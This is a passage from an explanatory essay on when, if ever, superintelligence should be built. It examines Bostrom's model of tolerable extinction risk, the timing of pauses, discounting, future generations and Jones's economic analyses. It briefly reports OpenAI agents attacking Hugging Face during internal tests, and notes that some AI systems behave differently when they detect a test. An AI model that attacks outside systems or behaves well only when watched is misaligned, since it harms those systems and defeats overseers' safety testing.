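Learning from incidents also requires people to hear about them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, report and analyse AI incidents inconsistently. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system closer to those in other security-critical industries. Developers would decide in advance what counts as an incident and promptly report any to a government agency, which would contain the danger and then strengthen defences against future incidents. Under such rules, OpenAI might have had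 to report its agents' behaviour in May, before they reached Hugging Face.

Even an effective warning could come too late. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says dangerous AI might arrive in six months to two years, so people could heed the warning, form coalitions and debate laws, and still lose. Before the Hugging Face incident, the writer had counted on society to react within five to ten years.

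Governments can act faster than that when they have prepared. The United States passed a much stricter drug law in October 1962, less than a year after a German company withdrew thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for reform since 1959, and the scandal revived a bill already before Congress. A warning shot is more likely to help if someone has written the law beforehand.

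## How much risk of death would much longer lives justify?

Someone can accept that a superintelligence might kill everyone and leave no second try, and still want companies to build one because success could add centuries to people's lives. Bostrom made the most detailed case for this view in February 2026.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, to which opponents often compare it. A patient with advanced heart disease may have only months to live without an operation. The operation brings a much higher risk of dying today, but a patient who survives it gains many healthy years. Forgoing superintelligence is like refusing the operation, because the present 170,000 deaths a day would continue.

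The comparison allows for waiting, since a patient may postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available, at the risk of dying first. But it fits badly because the average person has decades left, not months like the heart patient. And a failed superintelligence would kill even people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a failed operation kills only the patient who agreed to it.

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, on which the only interests that matter are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the interests of possible future people matter too, but he leaves those for later work.

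### Where the 97% comes from

The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years here.

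Let r again be the probability of failure. Launching gives people 1,400 × (1 − r) years on average, which is more than 40 if

r < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general rule also allows for how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. A life now is worth q₀/m₀ on average, and a life after success is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is the better bet if (1 − r) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, or in other words if

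r < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after success is also twice as good, the tolerable risk rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the tolerable risk is 33%. These are limits on the risk of extinction. Bostrom would tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

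A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40, so someone who cares only about their expected years of life would accept a risk of death of up to 34 in 35. This is where the 97% comes from. The result therefore depends on how much more the longer life is worth, and on who gets it.

A reader raised the second point in the comments on the forum post where Bostrom published the paper for discussion. In the model, success lengthens everyone's life. If only one person in a hundred received the new therapies, average life expectancy after a success would be about 54 years, and the tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 25%. Even 25% is too high, because 99 people in 100 would be risking their lives for no benefit.

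Another commenter objected that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep other people in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death. The model doesn't include this outcome. If servitude were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of its probability would lower the tolerable extinction risk by two percentage points.

### Why discounting matters so much

Most of a 1,400-year life lies in the distant future. Many people care less about a year of life in the year 3000 than about next year, and economists represent this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future benefits count for less. At 3%, the value of a year of life halves for every 23 years it lies in the future.

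In the formula, a discount rate acts like an extra risk of death, so it is added to both m₀ and m₁. The yearly figures become 5.5% before superintelligence and about 3.07% after it, and the tolerable risk is

1 − 3.07/5.5 ≈ 44%.

A success that multiplied life expectancy by 35 would now multiply the value of life by only 1.8. The table shows the same calculation for other lifespans.

| Life expectancy after success | Tolerable risk, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate | With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good |
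|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% | 58% |
| 120 years | 67% | 30% | 65% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% | 73% |

A commenter complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary and that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch look even better. Bostrom replied that the number was somewhat arbitrary and was meant to show that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. He added that once the model includes discounting, even a billion-year lifespan wouldn't always justify immediate launch. The table supports this, since going from 1,400 years to an unlimited life raises the tolerable risk by only about one percentage point.

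If future years are discounted, the argument depends less on near-immortality than on whether superintelligence would make the next few decades much better. This makes the argument less exotic but easier to challenge, because ordinary medicine and weaker AI could also improve those decades.

Whether people should discount their own future at all is controversial. The 3% rate here reflects only impatience, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying before the benefits arrive. Someone who thinks a year of life is equally valuable whenever it comes should use the undiscounted figures. But the 97% depends on that view as well as on the facts about medicine and mortality.

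### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom's next model compares launching now with launching later, and lets the risk shrink as safety research advances.

Consider the effect of waiting one more year. A fraction m₀ of the people now alive die during that year, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − r of living another 1/m₁ years. In return, people get a year of ordinary life before taking the risk, and the risk itself falls. Waiting is worthwhile if these gains are larger than the loss, which is the case when

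fall in risk over the year > m₀(1 − r) − m₁.

In the model, m₀ is 2.5%, or one in 40. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a fifth of whatever risk remains each year:

| Years waited | Risk | Fall over the next year | Fall needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 16% | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 12.8% | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 10.2% | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

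So the best plan is to wait about three years and then launch, with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Waiting isn't justified if the risk starts at 5% and shrinks at the same rate, because it would fall by only one percentage point in the first year, and it would have to fall by 2.3 to make the wait worthwhile.

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a middling pace. In Bostrom's results, a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year justifies waiting 9.4 years. If it shrinks by 90% a year, 1.7 years are enough. If it shrinks by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, since they would mostly be dying while they waited for very little extra safety. If research achieves nothing, the model favours launching immediately even at a risk of 95%. (One of the published figures is wrong. As a commenter found, the wait for a 95% risk that shrinks by 1% a year should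 be about 31 years, not 14.)

However, the model overstates the harm of a short wait. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that rate would mean more than 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is 62 million, or about 0.76% of the population, because most people are young or middle-aged and most of their risk of death lies decades ahead.

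This makes a large difference when the alternative is a delay of a few years, but very little when it is never to launch. With the actual death rate, the 20% risk in the table justifies waiting about eight years instead of three, and the 5% risk justifies about two years instead of none. Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the same 2.5%, so they also make short delays look worse than they are.

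Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it makes the distant rewards of success less valuable compared with staying alive now. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after success is much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life soon.

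### What if people dislike gambling with their lives?

Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die today or live twice as long. But in the models discussed so far, that bet is fair, because the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first, apart from any discounting.

Bostrom therefore adds risk aversion by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before. The main version raises the discounted, quality-adjusted amount of life to the power 0.74, a figure based on research in health economics. Without discounting, a life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, rather than 35 times, and the tolerable risk falls from 97% to 93%. With the 3% discount rate, the tolerable risk falls from 44% to 35%.

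That is a mild form of risk aversion. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but would still accept a 40% chance of dying today in order to double the rest of their life. Many people with decades ahead of them would surely refuse that too.

Häggström expects ordinary people to be far more cautious. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, and people often answer strange questions badly. But under the formula, someone who won't accept even a 1% risk for themselves must think the much longer life is worth at most about 1% more than the one they have.

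Hardly anyone who would take a drug to stay healthy at 90 can believe that. More likely, people who refuse are considering more than their own lifespan. They may distrust the promise, or care about everyone else who would die.

Risk aversion doesn't greatly change the recommended waits. If life after success is twice as good, the discount rate is 3% and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, an initial 50% risk justifies waiting 8.4 years, compared with 6.7 without risk aversion. After that wait, the launch would still have about a 21% chance of killing everyone. In these models, the best time to launch is when further waiting would do more harm than good, and the risk can still be very high at that point.

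### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, safety research makes steady progress and a superintelligence could be launched at any time. Bostrom then divides the future into a period before AGI is available and a possible pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to move fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easy problems.

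One of the scenarios starts with AGI already available. The last column shows what would happen to a 20% risk:

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 14% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

The best pause in this case is 1.3 years. It would be 3.6 months for a 5% risk and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. All three pauses end exactly when a stage ends, so their lengths largely reflect the stage lengths that Bostrom chose. He gives reasons to expect a burst of progress but no measurements of how long it would last.

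If the most valuable safety work can begin only once AGI exists, it may be better to develop AGI sooner. In one scenario, AGI would normally be five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. With a starting risk of 20%, or even 50%, the best policy in the model is to develop AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

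The advice assumes that the system is safe to build and study before launch, because all the danger in the model comes at launch. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, before any release. A far more capable system might act before its developer chose to end the pause. If building and studying the system is itself dangerous, reaching that stage quickly brings some of the risk forward and leaves less time to prepare for it.

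Someone would also have to carry out the pause. Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, which requires no new law. But he estimates that any such lead is only a few months, and several of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year. A longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate, and he lists many ways that could backfire.

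### Would safety tests or better medicine change the timing?

Developers who fix a launch date in advance can't act on what they might learn along the way. Bostrom therefore also models a policy of launching sooner if a system passes its safety tests and later if it fails them. In the model, nobody knows the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a new test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the probability that a system fails a test equals its risk.

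The average risk starts at 50%. If nothing else changed, passing one test would reduce it to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would nearly always have failed. But the benefits of testing are modest. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers launch sooner when their systems keep passing.

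These tests are crude, and better ones would help more. But the model also makes the optimistic assumption that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Some AI systems already behave differently when they detect a test. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

Medical progress could change the timing much more. Suppose people became confident that, even without AGI, the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Bostrom says it might then make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to survive the delay. But if AI just short of AGI made wars or engineered diseases more likely, waiting would become more dangerous.

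A commenter objected that Bostrom models the effects of such a medical breakthrough but never estimates its likelihood, although it could overturn his conclusion. Bostrom gave no probability in his reply, but said that progress on ageing has been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. It is equally a reason to find out what weaker AI can do for medicine before risking everyone's life on superintelligence.

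### Should the worst off decide the timing?

The best date differs from person to person. With a 3% discount rate, the formula gives a tolerable risk of 87% for someone who expects to live five more years, but only 34% for someone who expects to live 60 more. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and, if they are dying, less time to wait.

Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch because it gives extra weight to the people with the most to gain from one. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite their younger populations, which might otherwise favour delay.

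One objection is that a person of 80 has already had a full life, so society should give priority to the young, who need time more than they need a cure for old age. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because they now tend to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, old people value their lives highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

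That is a good answer to the claim that old people's lives matter less. But the argument for speed also depends on judging who is worst off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If a launch fails, small children end up with the shortest lives. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out would give the children's deaths the most weight, which is a reason to wait until the risk is low.

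### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

According to a footnote in the paper, r can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter on Bostrom's forum post concluded that, in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that plan an atrocity. If living people care even slightly about humanity's survival, the gamble is worse than the plan, because the plan is sure to leave survivors.

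Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness and risk aversion. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also create extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, which some people would count against it.

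The first part of this reply is correct, and people who quote the 97% as Bostrom's recommendation misrepresent the paper. But the commenter answered that the later models have the same structure with smaller numbers. If a 50% risk shrinks by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic waiting model is when the risk is still 32%. Killing a third of humanity so that the rest can live for centuries would also be an atrocity. The difference between killing and letting technology advance doesn't fully answer this objection, because a company that knowingly launches something with a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

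The same commenter suspected that people who reran the model every year would never launch, because the recommended wait would always be a few more years. This objection fails because the risk falls each year, which shortens the recommended wait. In the earlier example, the wait reaches zero after about three years.

### What do people alive today want?

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out much of what living people care about. They want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that parents' wish to protect their children is a reason for delay, but children also want to save their ageing parents, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that AI might help people understand the world better, and that the wish for the world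 not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

That last answer is unconvincing. Some people alive today want humanity to continue, and a theory that counts the interests of existing people could include that wish without giving any weight to people who may never be born. Häggström similarly objects that the analysis considers people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences, so it leaves out his own concern for future generations.

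One commenter reran Bostrom's basic waiting model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to benefit future generations. For an initial risk of 20% that shrinks by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of almost 19%. Immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any case in the original table, and every wait was at least four years longer. The conclusion that long delays are rarely worthwhile therefore holds only if people care almost nothing about what happens after they die.

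Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, went further and compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he wouldn't endorse the view all things considered, but that it might form a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where different moral theories share power. He replied to Habryka that philosophers routinely work out what a single theory implies.

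Other commenters defended the view itself. One said it isn't a sign of selfishness, because many committed altruists doubt that creating new happy people does good while existing people suffer. Another pointed out that governments and families spend most of their effort on people who are already alive, and that couples are having fewer children. They thought a moral theory that treats billions of living people as negligible, because trillions might live later, isn't worth taking seriously.

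These are good reasons to reject the idea that the living hardly matter, but they don't show that the living care only about themselves. As Habryka replied, almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life.

The same defender argued that a pause would gravely harm the living, just as someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head harms the patient. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is safe, but if the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping the surgeon also protects people. The defender conceded that the case for going faster depends in large part on the risk being low, so the argument for longer lives can't replace the argument about safety.

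### Will readers take it as advice?

Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper to suggest that faster is better, then retreat to its careful assumptions when challenged. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" for the same reason. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first, leaving future generations for later, and saying nothing about whether people consent. He dreads that policymakers might read it.

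Bostrom conceded that such misuse was plausible, and said he had no special talent for staying "on message". He states in the paper that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and in the forum version he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. But the paper also ends with a slogan that sounds like advice, and people repeat slogans more than they repeat lists of assumptions.

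Häggström describes the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, which is only partly right. In many of the models, waiting for years is the best choice for someone who puts the risk at 50% or more and expects moderate progress in safety research. Even under the slogan, developers should pause once they have a working AGI, when they would have strong commercial reasons to deploy it. A company that cites Bostrom to justify its speed but has no plan for that pause is following only the part of his advice that suits it.

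## Does the answer change if future generations count?

Bostrom's 2026 calculation counts only people who will exist whatever humanity decides. If everyone who might ever live counts, people alive today become a tiny minority of those with a stake. Even a delay longer than their lifetimes can then look very short.

### Whose interests count?

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child who would probably be happy. On the person-affecting view, the child's happiness gives them no reason to go ahead, because if they don't, no one exists to miss out. On the impersonal view, it gives them some reason, though their own wishes may outweigh it.

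The main difficulty for the person-affecting view is that our choices affect who will exist. If a woman with a temporary illness conceives now, her child will have a painful life, though one still worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But these would be different children, so conceiving now makes nobody worse off. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) notes that any action with large effects on the future also changes who is born. The person-affecting view therefore gives people little reason to avoid ruining the climate of the year 2300.

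The impersonal view has the opposite difficulty. Future people could be so numerous that their interests would outweigh almost anything the living want.

The two views differ most about extinction. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. The survivors of the first war could rebuild. Parfit thought the second war would be far worse, because it would also prevent every later generation. If only the living count, the second war is worse mainly because it kills the remaining 1%.

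### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion people from ever living.

Bostrom then draws the opposite conclusion, that preventing extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, so a delay would lose a tiny fraction of what extinction would.

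Suppose the future will last T years and each year is equally valuable. Waiting d years loses a fraction d/T of that value, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than roughly d/T. If T is a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about ten million years. Waiting a century is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in ten million.

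In the comparison from the first section, counting future people increases the loss from delay, D, but it increases the loss from extinction far more. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else.

The ten-million-year figure depends on giving distant years nearly full weight. Bostrom writes that "some degree" of discounting wouldn't change the conclusion, but the rate would have to be very low. At 1% a year, cutting risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because they think suffering in 2200 matters as much as suffering now. But governments routinely discount future benefits, and a government that did so here could not use the ten-million-year figure.

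### What if something else kills humanity first?

While humanity waits to build superintelligence, it could be destroyed by a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom expects this background existential risk, the risk from everything except superintelligence, to rise as other powerful technologies appear.

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, weighs this risk against the risk of launching a superintelligence. It assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk for good and that a failed one kills everyone. The only goal is to maximise humanity's chance of reaching safety. If b is the yearly background risk and r is the risk of launching after t years, that chance is

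(1 − b)ᵗ × (1 − r).

Waiting another year helps if the proportional increase in 1 − r, the probability that the launch succeeds, is larger than the background risk for that year. The best time to launch is when the two are equal.

Suppose the launch risk is 20%, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting one year raises the probability of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. This is much larger than the 0.1% background risk, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain from each further year shrinks as the launch risk falls, and after 29 years it no longer outweighs the background risk. The table shows the best waiting time for other background risks.

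| Yearly background risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.6% |
| 2% | 2 years | 16% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Natural disasters add almost nothing to the risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on past catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that they have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Estimates that include human-made dangers are much higher and much less certain. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) gives two for this century, 1 in 6 and nearly 1 in 5. Both include the risk from AI, so they can't go straight into the model. The first is Toby Ord's, and he puts the risk from AI alone at 1 in 10, which leaves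 a little under 0.1% a year from everything else.

Critics are right that these figures are guesses, but launching at once is a mistake even if 0.1% is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The best wait would be 8 years at 1% and 51 years at 0.01%, compared with 29 years at 0.1%.

The best time to launch also depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. If it removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 79 years under the impersonal model, but under Bostrom's person-affecting model it is best to launch at once. If research achieves nothing, an immediate launch is best even under the impersonal model, since waiting only adds background risk.

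### Could faster growth make humanity safer?

In a 2020 draft, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's chances of survival in the long run. A society that stopped growing during this period would remain in danger until something destroyed it.

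Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later paper distinguishes two kinds of danger. State risk comes from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and builds up for as long as the dangerous situation lasts. If humanity spends a century at a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk is about 18%. If it passes through the same stages twice as fast, the total is about 10%. Transition risk comes from developing a technology, and moving faster doesn't reduce it, just as playing six rounds of Russian roulette quickly doesn't make them safer.

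Much of the danger from superintelligence is transition risk, because the catastrophe might happen when somebody builds it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth could either raise or lower transition risk, so their main argument for speed doesn't settle the question for superintelligence.

Their main result is also about speeding up all technologies together. They note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research. By the same reasoning, a government could encourage most technologies while holding back superintelligence. They say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

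That regulation also has to be sensible. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that fear of conquest can lead countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. Another critic, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspected that the argument fails if AI makes the peak of danger very high. The critic also thought society could spend more on safety without slowing growth.

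Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good reason not to halt technological progress as a whole, but it counts against a ban on superintelligence only to the extent that the ban would slow progress elsewhere.

### Would never building it waste the future?

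If people need superintelligence to settle other stars, or to survive for millions of years, never building it would forfeit most of humanity's potential.

Let r be the risk of extinction from building superintelligence, and k the share of its potential that humanity could achieve without it. Building superintelligence is better than never building it if 1 − r is greater than k. If k is 1%, even a 98% risk of extinction would be better than a permanent ban. Counting future generations therefore supports very long delays, but it also provides the strongest case against a permanent ban.

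It is far from clear that k is so small. *Astronomical Waste* describes a future that requires very advanced technology, which people might develop without superintelligence. They might take 10,000 years longer, but on this view that hardly matters. The stronger reason to think k is small is that people might not last that long. At a constant background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would survive for about 1,000 years on average. If superintelligence were the only way to reduce that risk, humanity would have to build it eventually.

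The leading proposals would allow this, because they forbid superintelligence only until certain conditions hold. But a temporary ban could become permanent by accident. If k is close to zero, a 1% chance of that is about as bad as losing 1% of the future, so the ban would have to lower the extinction risk by more than about one percentage point to make up for this. This is a reason to specify how the ban ends, which the Future of Life Institute's Statement does only vaguely.

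### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones takes a position between the two views. He counts future people but usually gives less weight to later years. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), he asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Without AI there is no growth. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". The value of a year of life in the United States is better founded, at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year.

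Another year of AI thus takes away 1% of something worth six years' consumption, a loss of 6% of a year's consumption. It also adds 10% to consumption, so people should run the AI for that year. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with the number γ (gamma):

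- If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich and carries a 33% risk of extinction.
- If γ is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before. People should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't run the AI at all in either case, because the cost starts at 12%.

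When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. If being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, doubling consumption raises well-being to 6.5, a second doubling raises it to 6.75, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. Nobody with these values should accept more than a one in seven chance of death for any amount of money. Jones adds that poor people gain more than rich people from extra consumption, so they have reason to accept more risk.

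The second model has a single choice between adopting AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
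| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half of the one in seven above, because ordinary growth would make people richer anyway. Halving mortality justifies a much larger risk, 25% by itself. It doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the value of extra years isn't capped as the value of extra wealth is. The model discounts future well-being by 2% a year, half of it because of mortality. Halving mortality lowers this rate to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable.

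Jones also tries giving later years almost full weight. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't reduce mortality, the tolerable risk drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, since there is more future to lose. But if AI also halves mortality, the tolerable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

That seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* only because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, which would deny every later generation the longer lives. If humanity adopted AI fifty years later, at a lower risk, nearly all of those generations would still benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further waiting no longer lowers the risk. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, which someone who agrees with Parfit would reject.

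Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) makes the first model more realistic by allowing 2% growth without AI. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by 5% or 10%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% or lowers it by about 0.4%.

Jones's more recent paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives another reason for caution. Its abstract argues that tasks AI can't yet do will hold back growth, because production is only as fast as its slowest step. Harm isn't limited in this way, since someone who uses AI to break into a virology lab needs only one weak point. If this is right, much of the risk could arrive before most of the wealth.

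### Should astronomical numbers guide policy?

Bostrom's arithmetic implies that a government should withhold a cure for cancer for a century if doing so lowered existential risk by one in a million. Hardly any voters would agree. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on this reasoning, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

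Jones (2025) gives supporting figures in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, half of which money could remove. If spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on reducing the risk every year for the decade, even if future generations count for nothing. If they count for as much as a second population the size of today's, the best share rises to 29.5%. Over ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1% without future generations and 18.4% with them. In a third of the simulations without future generations,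 the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

So the case for much more safety work doesn't depend on trillions of unborn people. But Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. A prohibition also delays cures, and a larger safety budget doesn't compensate the people who would die in the meantime. The case for a long wait therefore does depend on giving future people some weight, though it needn't be astronomical. The rerun of Bostrom's 2026 model showed that even modest concern for later generations can lengthen the best wait from months to years.

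### Will the danger ever end?

*Astronomical Waste* assumes that if humanity survives its present dangers, it could last for billions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should doubt this. If the risk stays high, humanity will survive one danger but soon die of another, so preventing the first achieves much less.

If the risk stays at 20% a century forever, humanity can expect to last about 450 more years, and one percentage point of risk is worth four and a half years of delay instead of ten million. Even a tiny risk adds up if it lasts. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction every thousand years, which leaves humanity less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a billion years.

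The astronomical figures therefore hold only if the risk falls almost to zero and stays there, and Thorstad finds little support for the claim that it soon will. Superintelligence is one of the few things that might make this happen, for instance by detecting every dangerous virus before it spreads. But Nielsen fears that it might also give people new ways to destroy themselves.

If superintelligence can't end the danger, neither side of the argument can appeal to enormous stakes. It is then harder to justify either a long wait or a high risk taken for the sake of humanity's distant potential. If superintelligence can end the danger, Thorstad's objection becomes a reason to build it eventually, and to accept a long delay if that makes success more likely.

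The objection also has to be almost certainly right for short delays to matter much. If there is even a 1% chance that the danger ends and humanity lasts a billion years, the expected future is at least ten million years long, and avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 100,000 years of delay. Someone who doubts that small chances of enormous outcomes should govern a decision can reject this argument, but the same doubt applies equally to risking extinction for a small chance of near-immortality.

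## Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?

People who give weight to future generations usually treat extinction as the loss of everything humanity might have become. Successionists think that if AI systems can have good lives, a future without people needn't be a loss, and might be better than anything people would achieve. On that view, L in the comparison from the first section would be small or even negative.

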